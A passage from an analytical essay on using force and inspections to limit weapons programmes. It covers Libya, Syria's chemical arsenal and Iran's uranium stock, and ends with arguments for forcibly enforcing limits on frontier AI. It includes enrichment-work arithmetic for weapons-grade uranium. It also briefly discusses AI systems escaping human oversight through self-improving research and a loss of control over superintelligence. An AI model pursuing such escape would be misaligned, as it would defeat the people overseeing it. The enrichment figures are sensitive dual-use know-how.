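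Scholars disagree partly because they are explaining different decisions. Sanctions and years of talks may account for Qaddafi's interest in a deal, the invasion of Iraq for his timing, and the seizure of nuclear equipment bound for Libya for how much he revealed. The American officials who described the deal also had reputations to protect. Clinton's officials stressed the talks they had started, while Bush's stressed the war. Jentleson and Whytock credit a combination of credible force and diplomacy, in which the United States asked for policy changes that Qaddafi could survive. The earlier record gives them some support, since the United States bombed Libya in 1986 over its support for terrorism, yet the Lockerbie attack followed less than three years later. But historians cannot tell from a single success how much each pressure contributed, and they have no records of Qaddafi's thinking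 comparable to the recordings of Saddam's meetings.

Washington rewarded Libya by lifting most US sanctions in 2004 and restoring full diplomatic relations in 2006, so for several years Qaddafi seemed to have escaped the assurance dilemma that Saddam had faced.

### The 2011 intervention and the lesson of Libya

Libyans rose against Qaddafi in February 2011. On 17 March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and two days later an American-led coalition began bombing Qaddafi's air defences and armoured columns. NATO then took over the campaign, which lasted until rebels killed him in October. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya*, a critical policy brief, argues that the intervention's main aim was to overthrow Qaddafi, though the governments involved said they were protecting civilians. For another ruler deciding whether to disarm, Qaddafi's fall probably mattered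 more than the reasons for the intervention.

Bush had offered better relations to leaders who gave up such weapons, and Libya had received what he offered. Nobody had promised in 2003 to keep Qaddafi in power or to ignore an attack on his own people. But disarmament is less attractive to a ruler if the safety it brings ends with the first serious revolt.

It is also unclear whether the weapons Qaddafi surrendered would have saved him. He still had about half of his declared mustard gas in 2011, and this did not deter NATO. The next government found several hundred mustard-filled munitions that he had hidden from inspectors. A nuclear bomb might well have deterred outsiders, but Libya's earlier record makes it doubtful that the country could have turned imported parts into a working weapon within seven years.

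In March 2011 a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman called Libya's disarmament a trick to leave the country open to invasion. In Iran, Ali Khamenei contrasted his own government's persistence with Qaddafi, who had sent his nuclear equipment to the West. In 2018, when President Trump's adviser John Bolton proposed Libya as a model for disarming North Korea, Pyongyang threatened to cancel a planned summit.

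These statements are good evidence that both governments found Libya useful as an argument, but weaker evidence that it changed what they did. North Korea had already tested two nuclear weapons before 2011, and still went ahead with the 2018 summit. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in 2015. Assad agreed to disarm less than two years after Qaddafi's death. The Libyan example may have led such governments to demand more in return, or to keep something back, but testing this would require records of what their leaders said in private.

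### The agreement with Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, killing an estimated 1,400 people, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). President Obama, who had warned Assad against using chemical weapons, prepared to bomb Syria but first asked Congress for its approval, which he looked unlikely to get. Russia then proposed that Syria surrender the weapons, and Washington and Moscow agreed on terms in September. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to ward off the strikes (AP, 2026). Russia, Syria's main ally, also put pressure on it, so it is hard to say how much the American threat achieved alone.

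Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the convention. Ships took them out of the country in the first half of 2014. An American vessel neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals shipped out that year and all 27 declared production facilities have been destroyed.

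Syria's declaration was incomplete. Since 2014 the OPCW has listed 26 gaps and contradictions in it, only seven of which had been resolved by May 2026. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. Assad's government had named 26 locations, but the OPCW has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. In Resolution 2118, the Security Council endorsed the deal and threatened measures if Syria failed to comply, but imposing them would have required another vote, which Russia could veto.

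### Chemical attacks after the handover

Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, and the following month a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), a commentary on the Ltamenah attacks, concludes that Syria had either withheld some sarin in 2013 or made more later.

Syrian government forces also attacked with chlorine, including at Douma in April 2018. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids using chlorine as a weapon but lets states keep it for peaceful purposes such as purifying water, so even a complete declaration would have left Syria able to make crude chemical bombs.

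A joint UN–OPCW investigation attributed the Khan Shaykhun attack to the Syrian government in October 2017. Russia then blocked the renewal of the investigators' mandate, and in June 2018 the OPCW's members set up a team to identify perpetrators. By January 2026 that team had issued five reports on seven attacks, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. The team blamed Islamic State for one, a mustard gas attack, and Assad's forces for the rest. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights after it missed a 90-day deadline to account for the weapons used at Ltamenah.

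### The strikes of April 2017 and April 2018

Three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, the air base from which it said the attack had come. American officials reported destroying about 20 aircraft. The United States avoided hitting a building where it thought Syria stored sarin, for fear of releasing it. Aircraft were flying from the base again within about a day. The strike was meant to deter further use of chemical weapons and did little damage to Syria's stockpile.

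After the Douma attack, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at a research centre near Damascus and two storage sites near Homs. The Pentagon said the strikes had set the programme back by years, but acknowledged that parts of it remained. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much chemical agent, if any, the missiles destroyed.

| Action | Known effect on the arsenal | Later events |
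|---|---|---|
| Inspection and removal, 2013–14 | Destroyed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, 27 production facilities and all declared empty munitions | Sarin attacks in 2017 |
| US strike, April 2017 | Destroyed aircraft; no known loss of chemical agent | Chlorine attacks, but no confirmed sarin attack |
| US, British and French strikes, April 2018 | Damaged or destroyed three sites; effect on stocks unknown | No later attack among those the OPCW team has attributed to Syria; the US alleged a chlorine attack in May 2019 |

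Inspectors eliminated far more of Syria's chemical weapons than missile strikes did. The strikes may have discouraged use more effectively, since no confirmed sarin attack followed the first and the chlorine attacks attributed to the government stopped after the second. But the government also had less need of chemical weapons as the war changed. The rebels in Douma agreed to leave soon after the 2018 attack, and the government was recovering most of the other areas around Damascus with Russian help. Removing 1,300 tonnes in 2014 may also have prevented much larger sarin attacks, but counting later attacks cannot show whether it did.

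The 2013 threat achieved more disarmament than either the 2017 or the 2018 strike, because Syria could avoid punishment by handing over chemical weapons. The attackers offered no such exchange in 2017 and 2018. They were punishing Syria for using weapons it denied having.

### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

After Assad's government collapsed, Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites to keep any remaining weapons from people its foreign minister called radicals. The new Syrian government chose to cooperate with the OPCW, whose teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. In early 2026 the organisation started reassessing the whole programme, including a full inventory of sites, equipment and munitions.

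Samples from decaying buried barrels revealed one chemical warfare agent in August 2025 and a second in January 2026. At another location, near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria reported them to the OPCW. Inspectors left the country in March 2026 because of the war with Iran and returned that spring. In May they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites in the north and centre. Syria's mission to the OPCW, quoted in Arab 48's *سورية* (2026), counted 54 bombs like those dropped on Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those fired at Ghouta in 2013.

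Syria then declared another production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, its first such verification in Syria since 2014. The bombs were empty, as Defence24 points out, so destroying them removed a means of delivery but no sarin. The OPCW had restored Syria's rights in July, before the full extent of the programme was known.

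The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states on 24 November 2026 that earlier that month a team had identified equipment suspected of being for the production or use of chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, Syria's state news agency). A budget shortfall may now slow the search. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* reports that the organisation lacks a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, largely because the United States has not paid its full share. Dallafior planned to pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria.

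### What field reports can establish

Inspectors can count a declared weapon, watch workers destroy it and certify the result. OPCW's *Syria Joint Mission Update* (December 2013) announced the destruction of all the empty munitions that Syria had declared. The announcement was accurate but did not cover undeclared munitions, such as the 42 bombs found in 2026.

Field samples can also establish that a chemical weapon was used and sometimes help identify who used it. Investigators of the Khan Shaykhun attack found that impurities in the sarin matched a precursor from Syria's declared stockpile. Removing the stockpile had given inspectors a chemical record to compare with samples from later attacks. The match alone cannot show whether Syria had hidden the precursor before 2014 or made a new batch by the same method. The bombs found in May 2026 suggest that Syria withheld munitions, but they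 do not show when it made the sarin.

An empty building is harder to interpret, because Syria may never have used it for weapons or may have moved the weapons before inspectors arrived. Air strikes add to this difficulty because, besides destroying weapons, they can destroy documents and scatter residues. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told *Arms Control Today* that Israeli strikes had complicated the search, and that he did not expect Syria ever to produce a completely accurate declaration.

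Field reports contain even less evidence of why Assad kept some weapons. He may have wanted them for use against rebels or Israel, or subordinates may have hidden them without his full knowledge, as some Iraqi officials did with documents. The new government says it has given the OPCW more than 100,000 documents, and it holds 18 suspects, including senior officers, whose testimony may help explain why the weapons were kept. But the suspects have reason to blame Assad, and the government has reason to expose his deceptions. As the analyst Nanar Hawach argues in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, Damascus treats cooperation as a way to earn sanctions relief and acceptance abroad.

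## Iran, 2010 to 2026: what uranium accounts and satellite images show

Syria's new government guided the inspectors who searched the country's sites in 2026. But Iran's Islamic Republic is still in power, and it has not let inspectors back into any of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The IAEA had counted Iran's centrifuges and uranium for years before then, so the effects of two earlier attempts to restrain the programme, one by sabotage and one by agreement, are much easier to measure than the effects of the bombing.

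### Sabotage at Natanz

Security researchers discovered the computer worm Stuxnet in June 2010. Journalists later traced it to the United States and Israel, which have never admitted responsibility. The worm targeted the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. It made the rotors spin too fast and then too slowly, which can break them, and it hid the altered code from the plant's engineers.

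Around the end of 2009, Iran took about 1,000 of the nearly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz out of service. Stuxnet is the most likely explanation, although Iran's early machines often broke for other reasons. Iran replaced them within months, and by November 2010 about 4,800 centrifuges were enriching uranium, compared with about 3,900 a year earlier. Officials in the Obama administration nevertheless estimated that the sabotage had set Iran back 18 months to two years. That estimate fits these counts only if Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster, and nobody can check whether it would have.

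### The 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. That stock would hold about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of what the IAEA assumes a bomb requires. Iran also cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, shipped some 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished heavy-water reactor with concrete. American officials estimated that breakout time rose from two or three months to about a year.

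The agreement idled about thirteen times as many centrifuges as Iran had lost around the time of Stuxnet, and inspectors could monitor the idle machines. But Iran kept them in storage, and the caps were temporary. President Trump cited the expiry dates and the lack of limits on missiles when he withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored sanctions. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments.

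Iran stayed within the caps for another year and then exceeded them in steps, some of the largest of which followed attacks. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons work, and within days parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent and restrictions on inspectors. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and two days later Iran announced that it would enrich to 60 per cent. Iran may have wanted more leverage in talks with the new Biden administration anyway, so the attacks may have affected only the timing of these steps.

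By October 2023 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), an article in the Texas National Security Review.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had not explained undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked the next day and kept bombing until 24 June. The United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists seven affected facilities that had held nuclear material: the enrichment plant at Fordow, two more at Natanz and four plants at Isfahan. The attacks also damaged the unfinished reactor at Khondab, near Arak, and two centrifuge production sites, at Karaj and in Tehran. Israel killed more than a dozen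 nuclear scientists.

At Natanz, Israel destroyed the above-ground pilot plant, where Iran had made some of its 60 per cent uranium, and the power supply to the larger plant below. Fordow lies inside a mountain, so American aircraft dropped twelve 30,000-pound bombs on it. Grossi expected very significant damage there because centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration. At Isfahan, the IAEA reported damage to four buildings on the first day, including a uranium conversion plant and an unfinished plant for processing enriched uranium metal, the form used in a bomb's core. The nearby tunnels, where Iran had stored much of its most highly enriched uranium, appear to have survived.

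Within ten days, officials had published or leaked very different estimates of the delay.

| Source | Date in 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked preliminary report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency | 24 June | A few months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | Many years |
| John Ratcliffe, CIA director | 25 June | Key facilities would take years to rebuild |
| Rafael Grossi, IAEA | 28 June | Some enrichment could resume within months |
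| Sean Parnell, Pentagon spokesman | 2 July | One to two years, probably closer to two |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A state might get a few hundred centrifuges running in months but need years to replace its large plants. Each estimate also depends on a starting point. Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a weapon, and a delay to a bomb that nobody has decided to build is hard to express in months. The Israeli commission said the achievement could last indefinitely if Iran did not regain access to nuclear material, but many quotations left out that condition.

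### Why the missing uranium matters more than the halls

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the bombing began, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60 per cent material, and the IAEA estimated the other 8 kilograms from the plants' operating records. The agency had last checked the material a few days before the first strikes.

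Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which express how much sorting of uranium-235 from uranium-238 a plant has done. To turn an amount F of starting material into an amount P of product and W of waste takes

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f),

where f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in each, and V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]. The table applies this to one bomb's worth of uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 per cent. It assumes a single group of 174 centrifuges, each doing 5 units of work a year, a common estimate for Iran's IR-6 model.

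| Starting material | Uranium-235 left in the waste | Work for one bomb | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 5,400 units | About 6 years |
| Enriched to 5% | 1% | 1,070 units | About 15 months |
| Enriched to 20% | 5% | 260 units | About 16 weeks |
| Enriched to 60% | 20% | 62 units | About 4 weeks |

Iran has therefore done about 99 per cent of the work needed to enrich its 60 per cent uranium to weapons grade. The calculation in the table gives nine weapons from the stock instead of the IAEA's ten, because it assumes that some uranium-235 stays in the waste. A state could also use 60 per cent uranium in a crude device without enriching it further.

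The times exclude installing and starting the machines, turning the gas into metal and building the weapon. Even so, they show why destroying large halls achieves less than it appears to. Iran needed large plants to make its stock, but it could finish the enrichment with 174 centrifuges, which would fit in a modest workshop and are under 1 per cent of the roughly 20,000 it had before June 2025.

Nobody outside Iran knows whether it has a spare set of centrifuges. Inspectors have had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make centrifuge parts, so the number of centrifuges Iran had was already uncertain when the bombing started. The uranium is easy to move because it fits in a few dozen cylinders about the size of divers' tanks.

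Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, argued soon after the strikes that Iran could not make a weapon without a conversion plant, and that its plant was gone. His point about the buildings at Isfahan is fair, but turning tens of kilograms of uranium gas into metal takes a much smaller plant than the one Iran lost, and the uranium is not out of Iran's reach.

In March 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency thought that slightly more than 200 kilograms of Iran's enriched uranium remained at Isfahan and that there was more at Natanz, according to Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) lists Fordow, an older tunnel at Natanz and nearby Pickaxe Mountain as other places where some may be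 buried. Rubble over a tunnel entrance would delay Iran for as long as digging took and as long as someone was watching for digging.

Inspectors can also no longer verify the rest of the stock, 9,434 kilograms, most of it enriched to 5 per cent or less. This low-enriched uranium may contain more uranium-235 in total than the 60 per cent stock, but making a bomb from it would take about 17 times as much further enrichment work.

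### A second war and a failed framework

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and Grossi attended to advise on verification. The United States and Israel attacked Iran two days after the second meeting. Israeli aircraft killed Ali Khamenei on the first day, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him.

The White House's four declared aims went beyond the nuclear programme, and officials gave further reasons for the war. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that Rubio said Washington had to act before Israel struck and provoked retaliation against Americans, and that Iran was building missiles and drones as a "shield" around its nuclear programme. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, had told Congress in writing that Iran had made no effort since June 2025 to rebuild its enrichment capability.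 If she was right, the second attack was not a response to any rebuilding that American intelligence had detected.

The fighting created new aims. Iran attacked Gulf states, damaging data centres and other targets, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz became a separate dispute. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire on 8 April. The United States then blockaded Iran's ports, and on 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum meant to lead to a final settlement.

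The draft would have waived American sanctions without permanently ending them, and required Iran at a minimum to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Dilution is a real limit because it reverses enrichment. Mixing 440.9 kilograms at 60 per cent with natural uranium to reach 3.67 per cent would produce about 8.8 tonnes of material much further from weapons use. But Iran would then have held more than 40 times the stock that the 2015 agreement allowed. The dilution would have taken place in Iran under IAEA supervision, so inspectors would first have needed to be shown where the uranium was.

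The memorandum lasted three weeks before a dispute over shipping ended it, and the uranium stayed where it was. In July the United States resumed its attacks and accused Iran of breaking its commitments on the strait. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. On 19 July Iran's deputy foreign minister said that the United States had suspended all its obligations and that Iran was responding in kind.

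Trump's stated aims for the war are hard to reconcile. In remarks carried by the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad, he said the war was meant to bring Iran back to negotiations and stop it from developing nuclear weapons. Vestnik Kavkaza's *US-not looking for-agreement with Iran* quotes him as saying, "We're not looking for an agreement in any way, shape, or form." He added that he was not seeking a change of leadership but would not mind one. These remarks leave it unclear what Iran's leaders could do to end the attacks, which is the assurance dilemma that Saddam Hussein faced in the 1990s.

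Iran also hardened its position, ruling out on 9 November sending its enriched uranium abroad, according to International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026). Fighting continued. On 17 November American aircraft struck a missile launch site on the Iranian island of Qeshm, and the next day Bahrain and Kuwait fired at incoming drones and other aerial weapons, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

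### What the second war hit

IAEA documents show that the attackers struck nuclear sites again in 2026, although news reports conflict on this. The damage the documents record is mostly to entrances, supporting buildings and plants that do not handle enriched uranium.

| Site | Damage or attack recorded by the IAEA in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Natanz | Entrance buildings of the underground enrichment plant damaged by 3 March; further damage to non-nuclear buildings |
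| Bushehr nuclear power station | A structure about 350 metres from the reactor damaged; Iran reported attacks on four dates |
| Heavy-water production plant, Khondab | Severe damage, after an attack Iran reported on 27 March |
| Centrifuge workshop, Karaj | Struck again |
| Uranium ore processing plant, Ardakan | Attacked |

The last two entries come from a second IAEA report of June 2026, which the Institute for Science and International Security summarised. Part of the confusion comes from how safeguards rules define a "nuclear facility". A heavy-water plant is not one, because it holds no nuclear material, so an official can truthfully leave it off a list of nuclear facilities attacked.

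The institute complains that the agency publishes little more than a list of affected sites and omits places where Iran may have worked on weapon design, several of which Israel and the United States bombed. Because the agency is so cautious, governments and private analysts make their own claims, which readers find harder to check. But the agency has no inspectors at these places, and people trust its reports partly because it does not guess.

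### Inspectors at one power station

Before June 2025 inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day. The agency withdrew them that month for their safety, and on 2 July Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation. Even so, PBS reported that by February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power station still under construction. After the second war began they could visit only Bushehr, a Russian-built power station, which they inspected in June, September and October.

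The Bushehr power plant is the site least relevant to building a bomb because its fuel is low-enriched. Inspectors were there partly to prepare for moving spent fuel to a new store in 2027. Iran turned down requests to visit the Tehran Research Reactor and a laboratory where its scientists had experimented with separating plutonium in the 1990s, though the strikes of June 2025 had hit neither site.

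On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, covering all declared sites, including the damaged ones. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding that Iran account for its uranium. Araghchi blamed the resolution, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement and had already called it void.

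The board went further on 9 September 2026 and referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The four Western sponsors said in a joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026), that no technical or nuclear safety reason prevented inspectors from entering the damaged sites. In AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China can veto any penalty. They could not stop the Council from discussing Iran in late October, because procedural votes cannot be vetoed, but the discussion brought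 inspectors no closer to entering the sites.

The agency's next report, dated 13 November, describes a stalemate. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, published a condensed Persian text of it. In a letter of 3 November, Iran told the agency that Trump's open threats to attack its nuclear facilities again had removed the legal, technical and security conditions needed for inspections. Grossi has said he is ready to consider Iran's legitimate security concerns. He suggested returning to the Cairo procedures and encouraged Iran to begin with "technical and gradual measures".

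Iran's fear of attack is reasonable. It had inspectors in the country on the eve of the first attack and negotiators in Geneva two days before the second. But security does not explain all of its refusals. In February 2026 the IAEA asked to examine the design of the enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had not declared until 2025, and offered to do so in an office in Tehran. Iran did not arrange the meeting, although it would not have given inspectors access to any nuclear site. According to Reuters, the IAEA now says it is "increasingly concerned" about the plant, whose exact location it does not know. Iran says the plant was attacked too, but nobody can verify this because satellite operators would need to know its location.

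The same problem limits Grossi's statement to the Security Council that he had seen no attempt to repair any damaged facility. Davar, an Israeli news site, pointed out that he did not address Pickaxe Mountain or other sites where Israel and the United States suspect Iran has moved its work. The Western sponsors said in September that Iran was still developing new facilities. A government that expected more air raids would probably do as Iraq did after Osirak and build somewhere new before repairing a hall whose location its enemies already knew.

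### Why nearness to a bomb did not deter

Iran was bombed when it was closest to a nuclear weapon. It was a threshold state, one that could build a weapon quickly but had not done so. In theory, that status might have protected it, because an attacker would have to worry that bombing would lead Iran to build one.

The Texas National Security Review article examines how this happened, mainly from October 2023 to January 2025. It tests Matthew Fuhrmann's argument that the ability to build a bomb can deter when a state can make fissile material, has a great deal at stake and is not clearly seeking a weapon. Iran arguably met all three conditions and tried what Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation, the threat to build a bomb if attacked.

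At first Iran seemed to benefit. Its allied militias attacked American forces more than 170 times between October 2023 and early February 2024, and Washington's early responses were mild. Western governments chose not to censure Iran at the IAEA in November 2023 and March 2024 because they feared it would respond by expanding its programme. In January 2024 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said on television that the country had already achieved deterrence without a weapon.

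The threats became explicit that April. After Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Damascus, Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. While Iran waited for Israel's response, the commander responsible for guarding its nuclear sites warned that an attack on them would make Iran reconsider its nuclear doctrine. Israel hit only the air defences near one site. Iranian officials may well have thought the warning had worked.

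Over the next six months Iran lost most of what had protected its nuclear programme. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and destroyed about two-thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. In April, many of Iran's own missiles had failed to launch, and Israel and its partners had shot down most of the others. The programme therefore became both more important to Iran and easier to attack. Iranian officials toned down their threats and sought talks, while their scientists quietly worked to shorten the time needed to build a weapon.

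The article explains the failure with an idea from Tristan Volpe. A state far from a bomb cannot credibly threaten to build one, while a state very close to a bomb can, but struggles to convince others that it will hold back if left alone. By 2024 Iran had the second problem. In terms of the bargaining models, Israel could expect a large and sudden shift in power whether or not it attacked, so the threat of that shift gave it little reason to wait.

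It is less clear that Iran's case refutes Fuhrmann's theory. The article itself classes Iran as a country that deliberately kept a weapons option open, and Israel had long treated Iran's intention as beyond doubt. If the attacker's opinion determines whether the third condition was met, Iran failed it and the theory still holds. The evidence for what Iranian leaders believed is also indirect and comes from public statements, press reports and conversations with foreign officials. American restraint in late 2023 may have been due more to fear of a regional war than to Iran's centrifuges.

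Other governments could conclude from Iran's experience that they should stay well away from the nuclear threshold. They could instead conclude that they should cross it quickly and in secret, because the most dangerous time is just before the first weapon is finished.

### Whether recurring strikes can be a policy

Events have tested some of the predictions made in the debate over bombing Iran. In *Time to Attack Iran* (2012), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued that a carefully managed American strike could set the programme back by years and was the least bad option. Colin Kahl, who had just left the Pentagon, replied in *Not Time to Attack Iran* (2012) that Iran would expel inspectors and try to rebuild in secret. Kahl expected that the United States would then have to contain Iran for years, as it had Saddam's Iraq, and be ready to attack again at any time.

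Those who think the strikes delayed Iran's programme can point to the ruined plants and to sixteen months without visible repairs. Iran used to enrich uranium at three known sites and, as far as anyone can tell, now enriches at none. Israel and the United States bombed Iran for days, exposing how little its air defences and allies could do. The predicted rush to build a bomb has not visibly followed.

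Kahl was right about the loss of inspectors, the long containment and the second attack. Nobody has shown that Iran is rebuilding in secret, though that is hard to detect without inspectors. His critics could fairly answer that Iran had been reducing inspectors' access since 2021, so oversight was already incomplete before the strikes. But the most important part of it, the regular measurement of the enriched uranium, ended only in June 2025.

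It is harder to judge whether force has strengthened Iranians who want a bomb. Calls to reconsider the ban on nuclear weapons had spread beyond hardliners by the spring of 2024, more than a year before the bombing, so the strikes did not start the debate. The ban was a religious ruling by Khamenei. By killing him, Israel removed the leader who had brought Iran to the threshold of a bomb but whose personal authority had also kept it from going further. His son may keep the ruling, drop it or leave it deliberately vague, and outsiders have no records that would show which.

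Israel has gone furthest in treating repeated force as normal. In their article *Mowing the Grass* (2014), Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir wrote that Israel did not expect to settle its conflicts with Hamas and Hezbollah, and used force from time to time to wear down their capabilities and gain periods of quiet. In June 2025, days after the ceasefire, the defence minister, Israel Katz, said he had told the army to prepare an "enforcement plan" for Iran. The plan was meant to preserve Israel's freedom to fly over the country and prevent progress on nuclear weapons and missiles.

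The policy has some appeal because Israel never has to win the argument about what Iran intends if it can spot rebuilding early and strike it easily. Digging out a tunnel or building a new plant takes months, which gives Israel time to notice. Israel's killing of a Hamas leader in a guarded house in Tehran in 2024 also showed how deeply its agents had penetrated Iran.

The record since June 2025 fits the idea of "mowing the grass" poorly. The allies struck again after eight months, a shorter interval than any used in earlier calculations about repeated strikes, although neither the IAEA nor American intelligence had reported any rebuilding of enrichment plants. Suspicion was enough to prompt the strikes, and will remain enough while inspectors are absent and the uranium is missing. The second round brought a blockade, attacks on Gulf states and higher fuel prices, which became a liability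 for Trump's party before the November elections, according to Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* (2026). The approach is meant for an enemy that can do only limited harm in return, but Iran can do a great deal because it lies on the Strait of Hormuz.

The strongest reason to call recurring strikes a trap is that each attack gives Iran another reason to keep inspectors out, and their absence gives the attackers a reason to strike again. Supporters of the strikes could reply that Iran can end this cycle at any time by showing inspectors the uranium. Iran might do so if it believed that the threats would then stop.

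### What images and accounts leave out

In early February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels in satellite images. It could not tell whether the vehicles were bringing uranium out, taking equipment in or helping to seal the entrance against another attack. It asked for a visit, and the war began three weeks later.

Satellite images cannot show the enrichment level of gas in a closed cylinder, the number of centrifuges in a basement, what the surviving engineers know, or what the new leader has ordered. A lack of activity is reassuring only at the sites being watched, and Iran kept Fordow secret for years before Western governments exposed it in 2009.

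The uranium account is precise to a tenth of a kilogram, but it describes the stock on 13 June 2025. The IAEA has lacked continuity of knowledge of the stock for more than a year, and inspectors cannot restore it simply by returning. They would have to find the cylinders, measure them and compare the total with the old figure. If they found 400 kilograms, the missing 40.9 would contain about 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235, almost exactly one bomb's worth. Iran might say, perhaps truthfully, that the bombing had burst some cylinders or buried them beyond recovery. Iraq could not prove what it had blown up in 1991, and Iran would face demands for proof from the countries that bombed it.

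## Proposals to enforce limits on frontier AI programmes by force

No state is publicly known to have attacked another's AI programme to keep it below a limit. Iran damaged data centres in Gulf states in 2026, but as part of a wider war, not to enforce an AI limit. American export controls keep some advanced chips out of China, which may slow its programme without force. With no enforcement strikes or captured records to study, researchers rely on arguments, game models and a few tabletop exercises.

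### Why a lead in AI might give a reason to attack

A frontier AI programme is a company's or state's effort to build the most capable AI systems of the day. Several companies are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work. Some writers expect AGI to be followed soon by superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all mental work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would let a rival reach superintelligence alone. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research charity. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

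A rival that built a superintelligence and kept control of it could use it to develop new weapons, perhaps including some that defeated nuclear deterrence. If the rival lost control of it, every country would be in danger, including the rival's own allies. In either case, another government might think its survival was at stake.

The fear of domination is an extreme form of the commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Loss of control, by contrast, would also harm the government running the project, which gives both sides a reason to accept limits that they would reject in a pure contest for power.

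In the bargaining models, the motive for war depends on the size and speed of the expected shift in power. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a large and fast shift from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over all AI research and design their own successors with very little human oversight. Two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that one country could get so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a small lead into one that nobody could close. That depends on how fast fully automated research would go, which is very hard to predict.

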